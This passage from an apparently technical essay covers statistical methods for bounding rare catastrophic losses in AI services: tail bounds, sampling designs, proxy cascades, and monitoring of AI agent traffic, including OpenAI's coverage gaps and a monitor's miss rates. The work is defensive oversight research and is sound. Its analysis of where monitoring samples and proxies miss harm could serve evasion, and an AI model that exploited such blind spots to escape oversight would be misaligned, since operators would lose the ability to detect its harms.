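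The order-statistic interval is valid for one percentile, chosen before the operator sees the sample. A team that wants to inspect the whole distribution and then decide which percentile to report needs a bound that covers all percentiles together. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides one. For n independent draws, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of sampled losses at or below any value differs from the true share by no more than

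ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

At 95% confidence and 10,000 sessions, ε is 0.0136, or 1.36 percentage points, so the true median lies between the sample's 48.6th and 51.4th percentiles. The margin is the same at every percentile, which makes it far too wide in the tail. The inequality gives no upper bound above the 98.64th percentile. Bounding the 99.99th percentile this way would take about 184 million judged sessions, 18 times the day's traffic, while the order-statistic bound needs 30,000 sessions.

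The Berk–Jones bound reduces this penalty. The share of the population below the i-th smallest of n draws follows a beta distribution, which is much narrower near 0 and 1 than in the middle, and the bound sets the margin for each order statistic accordingly. In the invented service, the largest of 10,000 losses would be an upper bound up to roughly the 99.93rd percentile, with all lower percentiles covered at the same time. This is close to the 99.97th percentile that the sample can reach when bounding only one percentile.

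*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) compared these bounds on an image-labeling task whose loss lies between 0 and 1. For a single high percentile of the loss, the order-statistic method gave an upper bound of 0.166, Berk–Jones 0.179 and DKW 0.287. The losses observed on test data were between 0.13 and 0.15.

### The average of the worst cases

Expected shortfall is the average loss among the worst share τ of cases, such as the worst 1%. Machine-learning papers usually call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It equals the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

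t + (average of the excess of X over t, counting losses below t as zero)/τ

The best threshold is the percentile at which the worst share begins. Unlike a percentile, expected shortfall changes when the losses beyond that point grow. In the invented service, the worst 0.01% is 1,000 sessions with an average loss of about 100,009, and 100 of those sessions are catastrophic. The loss at the 99.99th percentile, where that group begins, is only 9.3.

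This sensitivity makes expected shortfall a better safety metric than a percentile, and also much harder to bound. Suppose that the operator knows the cap of 1,000,000 and that a day's sample contains no catastrophe. With 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of all sessions lost more than the largest judged loss. The upper bound on expected shortfall counts each of those sessions at the cap:

| Worst share of sessions | Expected number in the sample | True expected shortfall | 95% upper bound, cap known |
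|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | about 1,006 | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 10,008 | about 300,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | about 100,009 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row the bound equals the cap, because 0.03% is more than 0.01%, so every session in the worst group could be catastrophic. The sample of 10,000 contains about one session from that group on average, and none on 37% of days. A session drawn from the group has only a one-in-ten chance of being catastrophic.

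The effective sample size in this section is therefore n times τ, the expected number of judged sessions from the tail. For losses between 0 and 1, a theorem in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a bound that depends on the sample size only through this product. For the worst 1% of sessions in the invented service, the theorem gives a valid upper bound of about 130,000, but it is four times as wide as the bound from the simple count.

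*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) uses a construction to show why the rest of the sample can't help. If any distribution of nonnegative losses is mixed with zeros so that only a share τ of records comes from it, the mixture's expected shortfall at level τ is exactly the original distribution's mean. A method that could bound expected shortfall from n records could therefore bound an ordinary mean from about nτ records. The impossibility result for means carries over, so expected shortfall has no valid finite upper bound without a cap or a known limit on some moment.

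Under the moment condition, the error in a tail average grows sharply as the tail share τ shrinks. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known limit on the moment of order 1 + λ, with λ at most 1. With n samples, the best achievable error then shrinks as n^(−λ/(1+λ)), as it does for a mean, but is divided by τ. For the same n, moving from the worst 1% to the worst 0.01% therefore makes the error 100 times larger.

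However, their explicit bound for the plain sample figure can't be right as printed. Applied to the worst 99% of sessions in the invented service, it implies that the sample figure exceeds the true one by more than about 176 on at most one day in 1,000. But the excess is at least 190 whenever two or more catastrophes enter the sample, which happens on about one day in 200. As with means, a few extreme values distort the plain average too easily for it to satisfy such a bound.

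Prashanth and colleagues avoid this by discarding losses above a cutoff that depends on the known moment limit and rises as sampling proceeds. With a second-moment limit of 10 million, the cutoff in the invented service would reach only about 183,000 by the 10,000th session, so the estimator would discard every catastrophic loss in the sample. Its estimate of the expected shortfall of the worst 1% would be about 5.6, when the true figure is 1,006. Their theorem allows an error that large. The theorem's constant also depends on the unknown distribution, so an operator could not use it to compute an interval.

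Lower bounds are again easier. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) restates a pair of bounds by Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller. The upper bound requires a cap on losses, but the lower bound requires only a minimum loss, which is zero here. An operator can therefore prove that the worst 1% of sessions lost at least a certain amount on average without knowing anything about the cap.

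### The largest loss of the day

The largest judged loss is always a lower bound on the day's largest loss, but it is nearly useless as an upper bound. If a single session has the day's largest loss, a sample of 10,000 sessions out of ten million has a 0.1% chance of including it.

No other formula does better, for the same reason that no interval works for every average. If a single session's loss rose above the bound, the sample would miss that session 99.9% of the time, and the bound would not change. To bound the maximum with 95% confidence and no outside information, the operator would have to judge 95% of the day's sessions, or 9.5 million.

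The bootstrap's poor performance on maximum queries is thus only partly due to the bootstrap itself. Snell and colleagues' bounds have the same limitation. Their estimated distribution stays flat from the largest observation up to a known maximum, or to infinity if no maximum is known. Extreme value theory can extrapolate beyond the largest observation, but only by assuming a shape for the tail.

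### Tail guarantees for language models

Researchers have applied these bounds to language models mainly to keep responses below a toxicity target. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) used them to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. For each candidate prompt, the method scores the model's responses to a set of sample queries and calculates an upper bound on a chosen measure, such as a percentile or expected shortfall. It keeps only the prompts whose bound is below a limit, and developers can then choose the most helpful of these.

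In the main test, the researchers compared 20 prompts for the model Flan-T5-XXL on 3,500 queries. They required the 92.5th percentile of toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. The prompt with the best helpfulness score exceeded the limit on held-out queries. The response at its 92.5th percentile suggested sabotaging a roller coaster with a bomb. The prompt the method selected stayed within the limit.

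The guarantee assumes a bounded loss and queries drawn independently from the deployment distribution. It also does not limit the toxicity of the most toxic 7.5% of responses. A service that produces ten million responses a day could meet this target even if 750,000 of them had the maximum toxicity score.

Zollo and colleagues also tried to relax the assumption about queries. They had toxicity scores for 40,000 ordinary queries and wanted to bound the median toxicity on a set of deliberately harmful ones without scoring those. The unadjusted bound was 0.00078, slightly below the actual median of 0.00083, so it failed. Reweighting the ordinary queries to resemble the harmful ones gave a bound of 0.01541, which held but was about 19 times the actual median, even though the median is the easiest percentile to bound. The corrected method also still assumes that a given query has the same distribution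 of toxicity in both settings.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, bound expected shortfall instead, and use a cheap score to control it:

1. For each of a set of sample prompts, the model generates several responses. A machine gives every response a cheap score, and people rate its harm.
2. For each possible cutoff on the machine score, the researchers discard the responses at or above it and record the worst human rating among the rest.
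3. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the expected shortfall of these worst ratings across prompts, and choose the highest cutoff for which the bound stays within the target there and at every lower cutoff.
4. In deployment, the model generates responses until one scores below the cutoff.

The machine score can be badly wrong without invalidating the guarantee, because the human ratings determine the cutoff. A poor score only makes the service generate more responses before one passes. One test used LLaMA 2 7B and 10,000 prompts, with 60% of the prompts used for calibration. On the rest, the expected shortfall stayed within the target for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of losses. The "human" ratings in that test came from a toxicity classifier, and the machine scores came from a deliberately biased version of it.

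Chen and colleagues' main theorem holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit, although their introduction describes the guarantee as finite-sample. The theorem relies on a normal approximation, which can give far too low a bound when the sample contains no catastrophe. On such a day in the invented service, the formula would put the expected shortfall of the worst 1% of sessions below about 5.8, when the true value is 1,006. The toxicity test was a far easier problem because its scale had a maximum and its 6,000 calibration prompts included about 600 from the worst 10%.

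Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, tested the method with only 200 calibration points, on two image tasks and one text-emotion task. They aimed to keep the average of the worst 20% of losses within its target in 90% of trials, but succeeded in only about 84%. This shortfall is weaker evidence against the method than it looks, because they measured the outcome on test sets of 500 items, which have sampling error, whereas Chen and colleagues' guarantee concerns the whole population. Under a normal approximation, a perfectly calibrated 90% bound on the population figure would succeed in only about 86% of such trials.

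Shi and colleagues propose a replacement that holds at finite sample sizes. The sorted calibration losses divide the possible range into bins, and every way of distributing the future losses among these bins is equally likely. The method picks many of these arrangements at random, counts each future loss at the top of its bin, and computes the risk measure for each arrangement. In the same tests, its expected shortfall stayed within the target in 93% to 96% of trials.

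The top bin ends at the largest possible loss, which the operator must know. With 10,000 calibration sessions and ten million future ones, about 1,000 future sessions would fall in that bin on average, and up to about 3,000 with 95% confidence. The method would count each as a million-unit loss. It avoids the normal approximation, but its bounds for the invented service are roughly the same as those in the expected-shortfall table above.

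### Summaries that read every record

Some scores take little enough computation to run on every session, such as the number of tool calls, the money spent or the output of a small classifier. Percentiles of these scores have no sampling error. A day's total and maximum need only one running number each, and an operator could find the percentiles by sorting the values, since ten million of them fit in about 80 megabytes. Streaming quantile summaries, also called sketches, are useful when a service keeps separate percentiles for thousands of customers or combines records from many machines. They process each value once, store only a small summary and give approximate percentiles.

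**KLL**, which Zohar Karnin, Kevin Lang and Edo Liberty introduced in 2016, guarantees a small error in rank. It stores values in a buffer. When the buffer fills up, KLL sorts the values, keeps every second one, starting at random with the first or the second, and moves those it keeps to the next buffer with double the weight. If the rank error is 1%, KLL's estimate of the 99th percentile lies between the true 98th percentile and the maximum, with high probability. ReqSketch, a later design, makes the rank error proportional to the number of records above the requested point, so it is much more accurate near the top.

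**DDSketch**, which engineers at the monitoring company Datadog published in 2019, guarantees a small relative error in value. It groups values into buckets whose upper edges grow by a constant factor and counts the values in each. For a 1% error, each edge is about 2% above the last, and about 700 buckets cover losses from 1 to 1,000,000. The counts are exact, so the sketch always finds the right bucket. If it runs out of memory, it merges the lowest buckets, which leaves the high percentiles accurate.

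Ted Dunning's **t-digest** guarantees neither. It groups neighboring values into clusters, stores each cluster's mean and size, and interpolates between clusters. The clusters near the extremes are small, so the tail estimates are usually good. But Graham Cormode and colleagues showed in 2021 that some inputs make its error almost arbitrarily large, and that it can fail even on random draws from a very uneven distribution.

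Suppose that the invented service somehow knew every session's loss and asked each sketch for the 99.9995th percentile, which is 1,000,000:

| Summary | Guarantee | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| KLL, 1% rank error | rank, with high probability | anything from about 4.6 to 1,000,000 |
| DDSketch, 1% value error | relative value | 990,000 to 1,010,000 |
| t-digest | none | possibly a value between the ordinary and catastrophic losses, if a cluster mixes the two |

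For a heavy-tailed quantity, a guarantee on relative value is more useful than one on rank, because a small error in rank can produce a large error in value.

The service does not know every loss because it has judge verdicts for only 10,000 sessions. A sketch of those verdicts has the sample's full sampling error plus a small error of its own. A sketch of the proxy score covers all ten million sessions, but its percentiles describe the proxy score rather than the loss. If the proxy gives a catastrophic session the same low score as an ordinary one, DDSketch will report that score to within 1%, but the score won't reflect the severity of the session.

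## Choosing which sessions to examine

A proxy score can determine which sessions the judge sees, though it can't replace the judge's verdict. An operator who concentrates 10,000 judgments on suspicious sessions will find far more of the harm and usually estimate the average loss more precisely. But fewer judgments are left for sessions that look harmless, so the upper bound on the harm the proxy missed is looser.

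### Outlier indexing

*Overcoming Limitations of Sampling for Aggregation Queries* (Chaudhuri, Das and colleagues, 2001) describes a table of 10,000 rows, of which 9,900 hold the value 1 and 100 hold the value 1,000. The true sum is 109,900. To estimate it from a 1% uniform sample, a database adds up 100 rows and multiplies by 100. The estimate is right if the sample contains exactly one large value, which happens with probability 0.37. Otherwise, with probability 0.63, it is badly wrong. For example, the estimate is 10,000 if the sample contains no large values and 209,800 if it contains two.

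Their solution, outlier indexing, stores the extreme rows in a separate table. The database sums those rows exactly, estimates the sum of the others from a uniform sample, and adds the two results. In the example, all the other rows equal 1, so the answer has no error.

The best rows to store in the index are those whose removal leaves the remaining rows with the smallest standard deviation. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that these always come from the two ends of the sorted column, so the database only has to decide how many to take from each end. If the index and the sample share room for m rows, an index of τ rows leaves m − τ rows for the sample. The error is then proportional to S(τ)/√(m − τ), where S(τ) is the standard deviation of the rows outside the index.

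An index of the 100 catastrophic sessions would let an evaluator estimate the invented service's mean loss as 11 ± 0.02. Those sessions contribute exactly 10 units to the mean, and 9,900 judgments on the others would estimate the remaining 1 unit to within 0.02.

However, the database finds its outliers by reading and sorting the whole column, and a monitoring team would need ten million judgments to do the same. The method still works for losses that the service records, such as refunds that an agent issued. The operator can add those up exactly and use the judge only for harm that the logs don't record.

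### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling requires less advance knowledge. The operator divides the sessions into groups, called strata, using something known about every session, such as the proxy score, and draws a separate uniform sample from each group. If stratum h contains a share W_h of all sessions, and its judged sessions have an average loss of ȳ_h, the estimated mean loss is

W₁ȳ₁ + W₂ȳ₂ + …

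and its standard error is

√(W₁²σ₁²/n₁ + W₂²σ₂²/n₂ + …)

Here σ_h is the standard deviation of losses in the stratum and n_h is the number of judged sessions. For a fixed budget, the error is smallest when n_h is proportional to W_h · σ_h, which is called Neyman allocation.

Suppose the invented service's proxy flags 100,000 sessions a day, including 90 of the 100 catastrophic ones. The standard deviation is about 30,000 among flagged sessions and about 1,000 among unflagged ones. Neyman allocation assigns about 2,300 judgments to flagged sessions and 7,700 to unflagged ones. The unflagged group has ten catastrophes, but it is 99 times larger, so it contributes most of the uncertainty. The standard error falls from 32 units under uniform sampling to 13, which is still more than the true mean of 11. If the proxy flagged all 100 catastrophes, nearly all the judgments would go to flagged sessions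 and the standard error would be about 3.

### Learning the allocation from a pilot

In practice, the operator doesn't know these standard deviations. ABae, a system that Kang, Guibas and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Approximate Aggregation Queries with Expensive Predicates*, developed, estimates them from a pilot sample. It answers questions such as the average number of links in spam emails, where an expensive model or a person must decide which emails are spam:

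1. ABae sorts the records by proxy score and splits them into equal-sized strata.
2. It sends the same number of records from each stratum to the expensive judge. The results give estimates of p_k, the share of records in stratum k that meet the condition, and σ_k, the standard deviation of the quantity among those records.
3. It spends the rest of the budget in proportion to √p_k · σ_k.
4. It combines the records from both rounds into one estimate and calculates a bootstrap interval.

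The researchers compared ABae with uniform sampling on six datasets of text, images and video, with budgets of up to 10,000 judgments. The abstract reports labeling costs up to 2.3 times lower. The body of the paper gives the same number for the reduction in error, but a figure caption gives a reduction of up to 1.5 times. The caption fits the abstract better, because a sample 2.3 times larger reduces the error by a factor of √2.3, or about 1.5. The confidence intervals reached their stated coverage on every dataset.

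The conditions in these tests, such as a video frame containing a car, were far more common than one in 100,000. If the invented service used ABae to estimate the average loss among catastrophic sessions, with five strata and half the budget in the pilot, the top stratum would get 1,000 pilot sessions. Even if that stratum contained all 100 catastrophes, its pilot sessions would have only about a 0.1% chance of including at least two. ABae sets σ_k to zero in any stratum with fewer than two matches, so on almost every day it would have no basis for allocating the remaining 5,000 judgments.

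ABae's proof of accuracy also assumes light tails, specifically that the measured quantity is sub-Gaussian. Under that assumption, a stratum where only a small fraction p_k of records match can add at most p_k times a constant to the error. For losses, that constant can be so large that a stratum with a tiny p_k still accounts for most of the mean.

### Control variates

A control variate uses the proxy score to correct the estimate after a uniform sample has been judged. If the sampled sessions have unusually low scores, their losses are probably too low as well, so the operator adjusts the average upward. Kang, Bailis and Zaharia (2018), in *BlazeIt*, applied this idea to counting objects in video. Their system runs a small neural network on every frame and an expensive one on a sample, then calculates

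x̄ + c · (ā − α)

Here x̄ is the expensive network's average count in the sample, ā is the small network's average in the same sample, and α is the small network's average over all frames. The best value of c is −Cov(x, a)/Var(a), which multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two networks' counts.

In BlazeIt's tests, control variates reduced the number of frames needed for a given error by a factor of up to 1.7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. The paper's larger figure, a 14-fold speedup, comes from skipping the expensive network and returning the small network's average. BlazeIt does this only if the small network was accurate enough on earlier video, so the error bound fails if the new video is different.

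For the invented service, the correlation between the flag and the loss is about 0.03, because more than 999 in 1,000 flagged sessions are harmless. A control variate would therefore reduce the variance by less than 0.1%. It also would not change which sessions are sampled, so there would still be a 90% chance that the sample contains no catastrophe.

BlazeIt uses a Bernstein-type bound to decide when to stop sampling, and it estimates the range of values the bound requires from frames it has already labeled. Estimating the range this way is reasonable for the number of cars in a frame, but not for heavy-tailed losses.

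### Sampling in proportion to a score

BlazeIt can also search for rare events. It ranks frames by the small network's score and runs the large network on them in that order until it has found, say, ten frames with a bus and at least five cars. Kang and colleagues report speedups of up to 83-fold over the next best method. A safety team could look for incidents this way, but it couldn't estimate their rate from the results, because low-ranked sessions had no chance of selection.

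To estimate a rate or an average, every session needs an inclusion probability above zero. The operator can then give suspicious sessions a higher probability and correct for it by weighting each judged loss y by 1/π, where π is that session's inclusion probability:

estimated mean = (1/N) · Σ y/π

N is the total number of sessions and the sum covers the judged ones. A session with a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts as 20 sessions. The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are useless, although poor scores increase its variance.

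With perfect knowledge, the operator would make π proportional to the loss itself. For a yes-or-no outcome, the obvious substitute is a calibrated score a, the probability that the judge will say yes. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, proved that the square root of a is better. If E denotes the average over all records and every score is above zero, the variance of the estimated rate from n draws is:

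| Selection probability proportional to | Variance of the estimated rate, times n |
|---|---|
| 1 (uniform sampling) | E[a] − E[a]² |
| a | E[a] − E[a]² |
| √a | E[√a]² − E[a]² |

Sampling in proportion to the score is thus no better than uniform sampling. It finds more hits, but the occasional hit with a low score gets a large enough weight to cancel the benefit. Sampling in proportion to √a instead reduces the variance by the variance of √a, which is large when most scores are close to 0 or 1.

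By the same reasoning, when the metric is a loss, a session's selection probability should be proportional to the square root of the average squared loss among sessions with the same score. In the invented service, a flagged session should therefore be about 30 times as likely to be sampled as an unflagged one, the same split as under Neyman allocation.

### Pinterest's daily sample

The closest working example of such a metric comes from Pinterest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run for more than a year and estimates the share of views that went to posts violating a given policy. Each day it samples posts, has a language model label them, and publishes the estimate with a 95% confidence interval.

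A post with C views and a risk score s gets the weight

w = C^ν · (s^γ + ε)

and each draw selects it with probability p, its weight divided by the total weight of all posts. Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1 in production. The small constant ε is a floor that gives even posts with a score near zero some chance of selection. A post without a score can get the day's median score.

If Y is 1 for a violating post and 0 otherwise, the estimate is a ratio of two weighted sums over the sample:

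Σ(C · Y/p) / Σ(C/p)

The numerator estimates the number of violating views, and the denominator estimates all views, up to the same factor.

The number of views per post is heavy-tailed, but Pinterest can read it from its logs before sampling. When ν is 1, the view count C cancels out of C/p, which leaves the total weight divided by s + ε. A violating post with ten million views therefore can't distort the estimate through its views alone. An AI service can't sample by the size of a loss in this way if it learns that size only from the judge.

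To check whether a few posts dominate the estimate, Pinterest calculates an effective sample size. This section uses the version by the statistician Leslie Kish:

(Σa)² / Σa², where a = C/p

It equals the number of draws when all the values of a are the same, and falls as they become more uneven.

In production, violating posts were 6 to 11 times as common in the weighted sample as in one based on views alone. Dobi and colleagues also ran a simulation with 10,000 draws from 300,000 posts, 0.5% of which were violating. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%, but reduced the effective sample size to 8% of the draws. At a γ of 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at a γ of 1 because a few low-scoring posts had very large weights. The researchers recommend the smallest γ that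 yields enough violating posts.

The effective sample size may not reveal that a proxy is failing. When the researchers made the simulated scores much less accurate, the interval became 63% wider and the share of violating posts in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. But the effective sample size rose slightly, from 43% to 49% of the draws, because it depends only on the weights, not the labels. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violating posts in each sample.

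### Harmful sessions with low scores

Counting hits doesn't fully solve this problem, because the hits may all come from failures that the proxy detects. Suppose the operator of the invented service splits the budget evenly, judging 5,000 of the 100,000 flagged sessions and 5,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged ones. Each judged session then has a weight of 20 if it was flagged and 1,980 if it wasn't.

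On most days, this looks much better than uniform sampling. The sample has a 99% chance of containing at least one catastrophe, compared with 10% for a uniform sample. The estimated mean loss is usually within a few units of 10, with a reported standard error of about 4.

The missing unit comes from the ten catastrophes that the proxy didn't flag. The sample includes one of them on about one day in 200, and the estimate then jumps by 198 units. With these days included, the true standard error is about 15, nearly four times the one usually reported. The effective sample size is about 5,100 every day, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem.

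The upper bound on missed catastrophes is also worse than under uniform sampling. By the rule of three, no hits among 5,000 unflagged sessions leaves up to about 5,900 unflagged catastrophes a day. A uniform sample of 10,000 with no hits leaves up to about 3,000 catastrophes in total. The more the operator favors flagged sessions, the more catastrophes the sample finds and the weaker the bound becomes:

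| How the operator spends 10,000 judgments | Unflagged sessions judged | Average number of catastrophes found | 95% upper bound on unflagged catastrophes, if the sample finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 9,900 | 0.1 | 3,000 |
| Neyman allocation | 7,700 | 2.1 | 3,900 |
| Even split | 5,000 | 4.5 | 5,900 |
| Score with a floor of 0.001 | 900 | 8.2 | 33,000 |
| Flagged sessions only | 0 | 9 | none |

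The fourth row uses a Pinterest-style weight of s + ε, where the score s is 1 for flagged sessions and 0 for the others, and the floor ε is 0.001. A floor keeps the estimate unbiased, but a very low one provides little protection.

The bound matters most when a new kind of failure appears. Suppose that 2,000 sessions a day start losing a million units each, and the proxy scores them as harmless. The true mean loss rises from 11 to 211. With the even split, there is a 36% chance that a given day's sample contains none of these sessions and the dashboard still shows a mean of about 10. A uniform sample would have a 14% chance of missing them all.

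An operator who needs an upper bound should therefore first decide how many unflagged sessions to judge, based on how many missed catastrophes would be acceptable, and use only the remaining judging capacity for flagged ones.

Outside knowledge about the proxy could lower the bound considerably. If the operator knew that the proxy flags at least 90% of catastrophes, it could miss at most one for every nine it flags. Four hits among the 5,000 flagged sessions would then give an upper bound of about 200 catastrophes a day. But a detection rate measured on past incidents may not apply to new kinds of failure.

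### Selecting sessions with a recall guarantee

The share of all harmful sessions that a selection includes is its recall. SUPG, the system in Kang, Gan and colleagues' paper, tries to guarantee a minimum recall without relying on past data. The researchers developed it partly for biologists who wanted at least 90% of the video frames containing hummingbirds, which appeared in fewer than one frame in 1,000. SUPG works as follows:

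1. It calculates a proxy score for every record.
2. It draws a sample for the judge, with 90% of the selection probability proportional to the square root of the score and 10% uniform.
3. It uses the weighted results to estimate the recall at each possible score threshold.
4. It raises the recall target by a margin for sampling error, based on a normal approximation, and chooses the highest threshold that meets the raised target.
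5. It returns all records at or above the threshold, plus any hits in the sample below it.

Kang points out that this guarantee does not bound precision, the share of returned records that are real hits. Returning every record would always satisfy the guarantee.

In tests with a 90% recall target, thresholds set from a uniform sample without a margin missed the target in up to half of the runs, and recall was sometimes as low as 20%. SUPG, which uses a margin, met the target within its allowed failure rate. It also worked on changed data because it collects new labels for each query. When the target was 95%, a threshold chosen on the original images had a recall of 54% on images with added fog, while SUPG's average recall was 100%.

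Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and it could fail on almost every day of the invented service. Suppose the proxy scores each session 1 (flagged) or 0 (unflagged) and flags only 50 of the 100 catastrophes. SUPG would sample about 9,000 flagged sessions and 1,000 unflagged ones for judging. On about 98% of days, the sample would contain flagged catastrophes but no unflagged ones. Estimated recall would then be 100% with no apparent uncertainty, so SUPG would return the flagged sessions with a guarantee that they contain at least 90% of the catastrophes, although they contain only half.

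Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, found cases in which SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, although the allowed failure rate was 10%. Their alternative, BARGAIN, replaces the normal approximation with a test based on Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method, which is valid at any sample size. It also samples more efficiently by starting with the highest threshold, collecting enough labels to check whether it meets the target, and moving down one threshold at a time until one appears to fail. Across eight datasets, BARGAIN avoided up to 86% more calls to the expensive model than SUPG when the target was overall accuracy, but improved precision by at most 19% when the target was recall.

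Recall is harder because it depends on hits that the proxy missed. Zeighami and colleagues proved that when a dataset has few true hits, no method can both guarantee a recall target and return a selection precise enough to be useful. They therefore offer a weaker guarantee that should hold in realistic cases but not in the worst case.

For example, if the invented service's flagged sessions contain 90 catastrophes, proving 90% recall requires showing that the 9.9 million unflagged sessions contain at most ten more. Showing this with 95% confidence requires judging about 2.4 million unflagged sessions and finding no catastrophes, which is 236 times the daily budget for all sessions.

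### Proxy cascades in practice

A proxy cascade uses the cheap score to decide most records and sends only the uncertain ones to the expensive model. It accepts scores above an upper threshold as a yes and scores below a lower threshold as a no. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, compared four such systems in November 2026 on ten collections of documents, including court opinions, emails and film scripts. They asked each system to agree with the expensive model on 95% of documents, with a 5% allowance for failure. With the Qwen family of models, the results were:

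| System | Runs that met the target | Expensive-model calls avoided |
|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 982 of 1,000 | 83% |
| BARGAIN | 988 of 1,000 | 49% |
| ScaleDoc | 850 of 1,000 | 51% |
| Task Cascade | 8 of 10 | 79% |

LOTUS uses SUPG's sampling method and a normal approximation, so its reliability seems to conflict with Zeighami and colleagues' findings. Sample size may explain much of the difference. Each system calibrated its thresholds on a 10% sample of each collection, and that sample usually contained about 1,000 documents or more. All of LOTUS's failures occurred on the two smallest collections, where the samples contained only about 50 and 100 documents. Hou and colleagues note that these collections also had the longest documents and required difficult judgments.

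An accuracy target is unsuitable for rare harm, however reliably a system meets it. A cascade that marked every session of the invented service as harmless would be 99.999% accurate. Hou and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they varied the share of positive documents. With 10% positives, the systems' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, differed by more than 20 percentage points, even though the accuracy of LOTUS and BARGAIN stayed fairly stable.

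Avoiding calls to the expensive model doesn't necessarily save money. Task Cascade cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as running the expensive model on every document, because designing and testing its proxy questions cost so much.

### When to examine every session

Sampling has little advantage when the required sample is close to the whole population. A 10% error target requires judging 7.6 million of the 10 million sessions. Judging the other 2.4 million would take about a third more work and eliminate the sampling error.

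Examining every session also makes it possible to respond to individual incidents, most of which a sample would miss. If the invented service's losses are in dollars, judging every session at ten cents each would pay for itself if it prevented 1% of those losses.

OpenAI reported in 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model. The monitor received each agent's full conversation, including its reasoning and tool calls, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups.

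The sessions in that gap are few, but they aren't a random selection. In the invented service, 0.1% of traffic is 10,000 sessions, enough to contain all 100 catastrophes. A random selection of that size would have about a 90% chance of containing none. But if the unmonitored sessions came from unusual setups, the monitored sessions would provide no bound on the harm among them, and the operator would have to monitor those setups or sample them separately.

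A model that reviews every session also makes errors. If human judgment is the reference, the monitor's verdict is another proxy score, so people need to review a random sample of the sessions it cleared. If they reviewed 1,000 of these sessions and found no missed incidents, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 30,000 sessions a day at the invented service's volume.

An operator who can't judge every session could still judge all the sessions that could do great harm. This would be a form of outlier indexing based on the largest loss a session could cause, which the operator can know in advance if the service enforces limits on what agents can do. Suppose that only 5,000 sessions a day have permissions that could cause a loss of more than 10,000 units, and that all 100 catastrophes occur among them. The operator judges all 5,000 and finds that they contribute 10 units to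 the mean loss. The operator then judges a uniform sample of 5,000 of the remaining sessions. None of these can lose more than 10,000 units, so if the sample contains only ordinary losses, the upper bound for the remaining sessions is about 7 units. The upper bound on the overall mean loss is then about 17, compared with about 300 from a uniform sample of 10,000 sessions in which any session could lose a million.

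## Estimating events too rare to appear in a sample

A failure that hasn't happened yet can't appear in any sample of past sessions, so researchers estimate its probability by testing the model itself. Importance sampling and splitting make the failure more common in the test and then correct for the change. Both can give unbiased estimates without any assumption about the tail, but their error bars can be as misleading as those computed from a database of past sessions. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the largest observed values and extends it, which works only if the tail keeps its shape beyond the data.

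### Importance sampling

The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, far too small to estimate by flipping fair coins. Importance sampling flips a biased coin instead. If the biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, 58% of runs have at least 90 heads. Each of these runs gets a weight equal to its probability under the fair coin divided by its probability under the biased one. About 510 runs give a relative standard error of 10%.

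For a language model, the biased coin is a proposal model, usually a version of the original altered to misbehave more often. If it generates n responses, the estimated probability of a harmful response is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge marks response x as harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of producing x, and q(x) is the proposal model's. The ratio p(x)/q(x) weights each sampled response, as 1/π does in a weighted sample of live traffic.

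Suppose a model answers a certain prompt harmfully once in 100,000 responses, and a proposal model does so in 10% of responses. If every harmful answer is 10,000 times as likely under the proposal, each has a weight of 0.0001. About 100 of 1,000 responses sampled from the proposal are harmful, so the estimated rate is about 100 × 0.0001/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Its relative standard error is about 9.5%. Direct sampling would need about 11 million responses for the same precision.

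The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original can, but this condition does not guarantee that the error bar is reliable.

### When the weights are heavy-tailed

A real proposal won't make every kind of harmful answer more common by the same factor. Suppose 10% of the original model's harmful answers are blatant and 90% are subtle. The proposal gives blatant answers in 10% of its responses, but gives subtle ones at the original's rate of about 9 in a million. A blatant answer then has a weight of 0.00001 and a subtle one a weight of 1.

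A sample of 1,000 responses has a 99.1% chance of containing no subtle answer. In that case, the estimate is about 1 in a million with a 95% interval of roughly ±19%, although the true rate is ten times higher. If the sample does contain one, the estimate jumps to about 1 in 1,000, 100 times too high. The error bar is misleading for the same reason as the one for the invented service's average loss.

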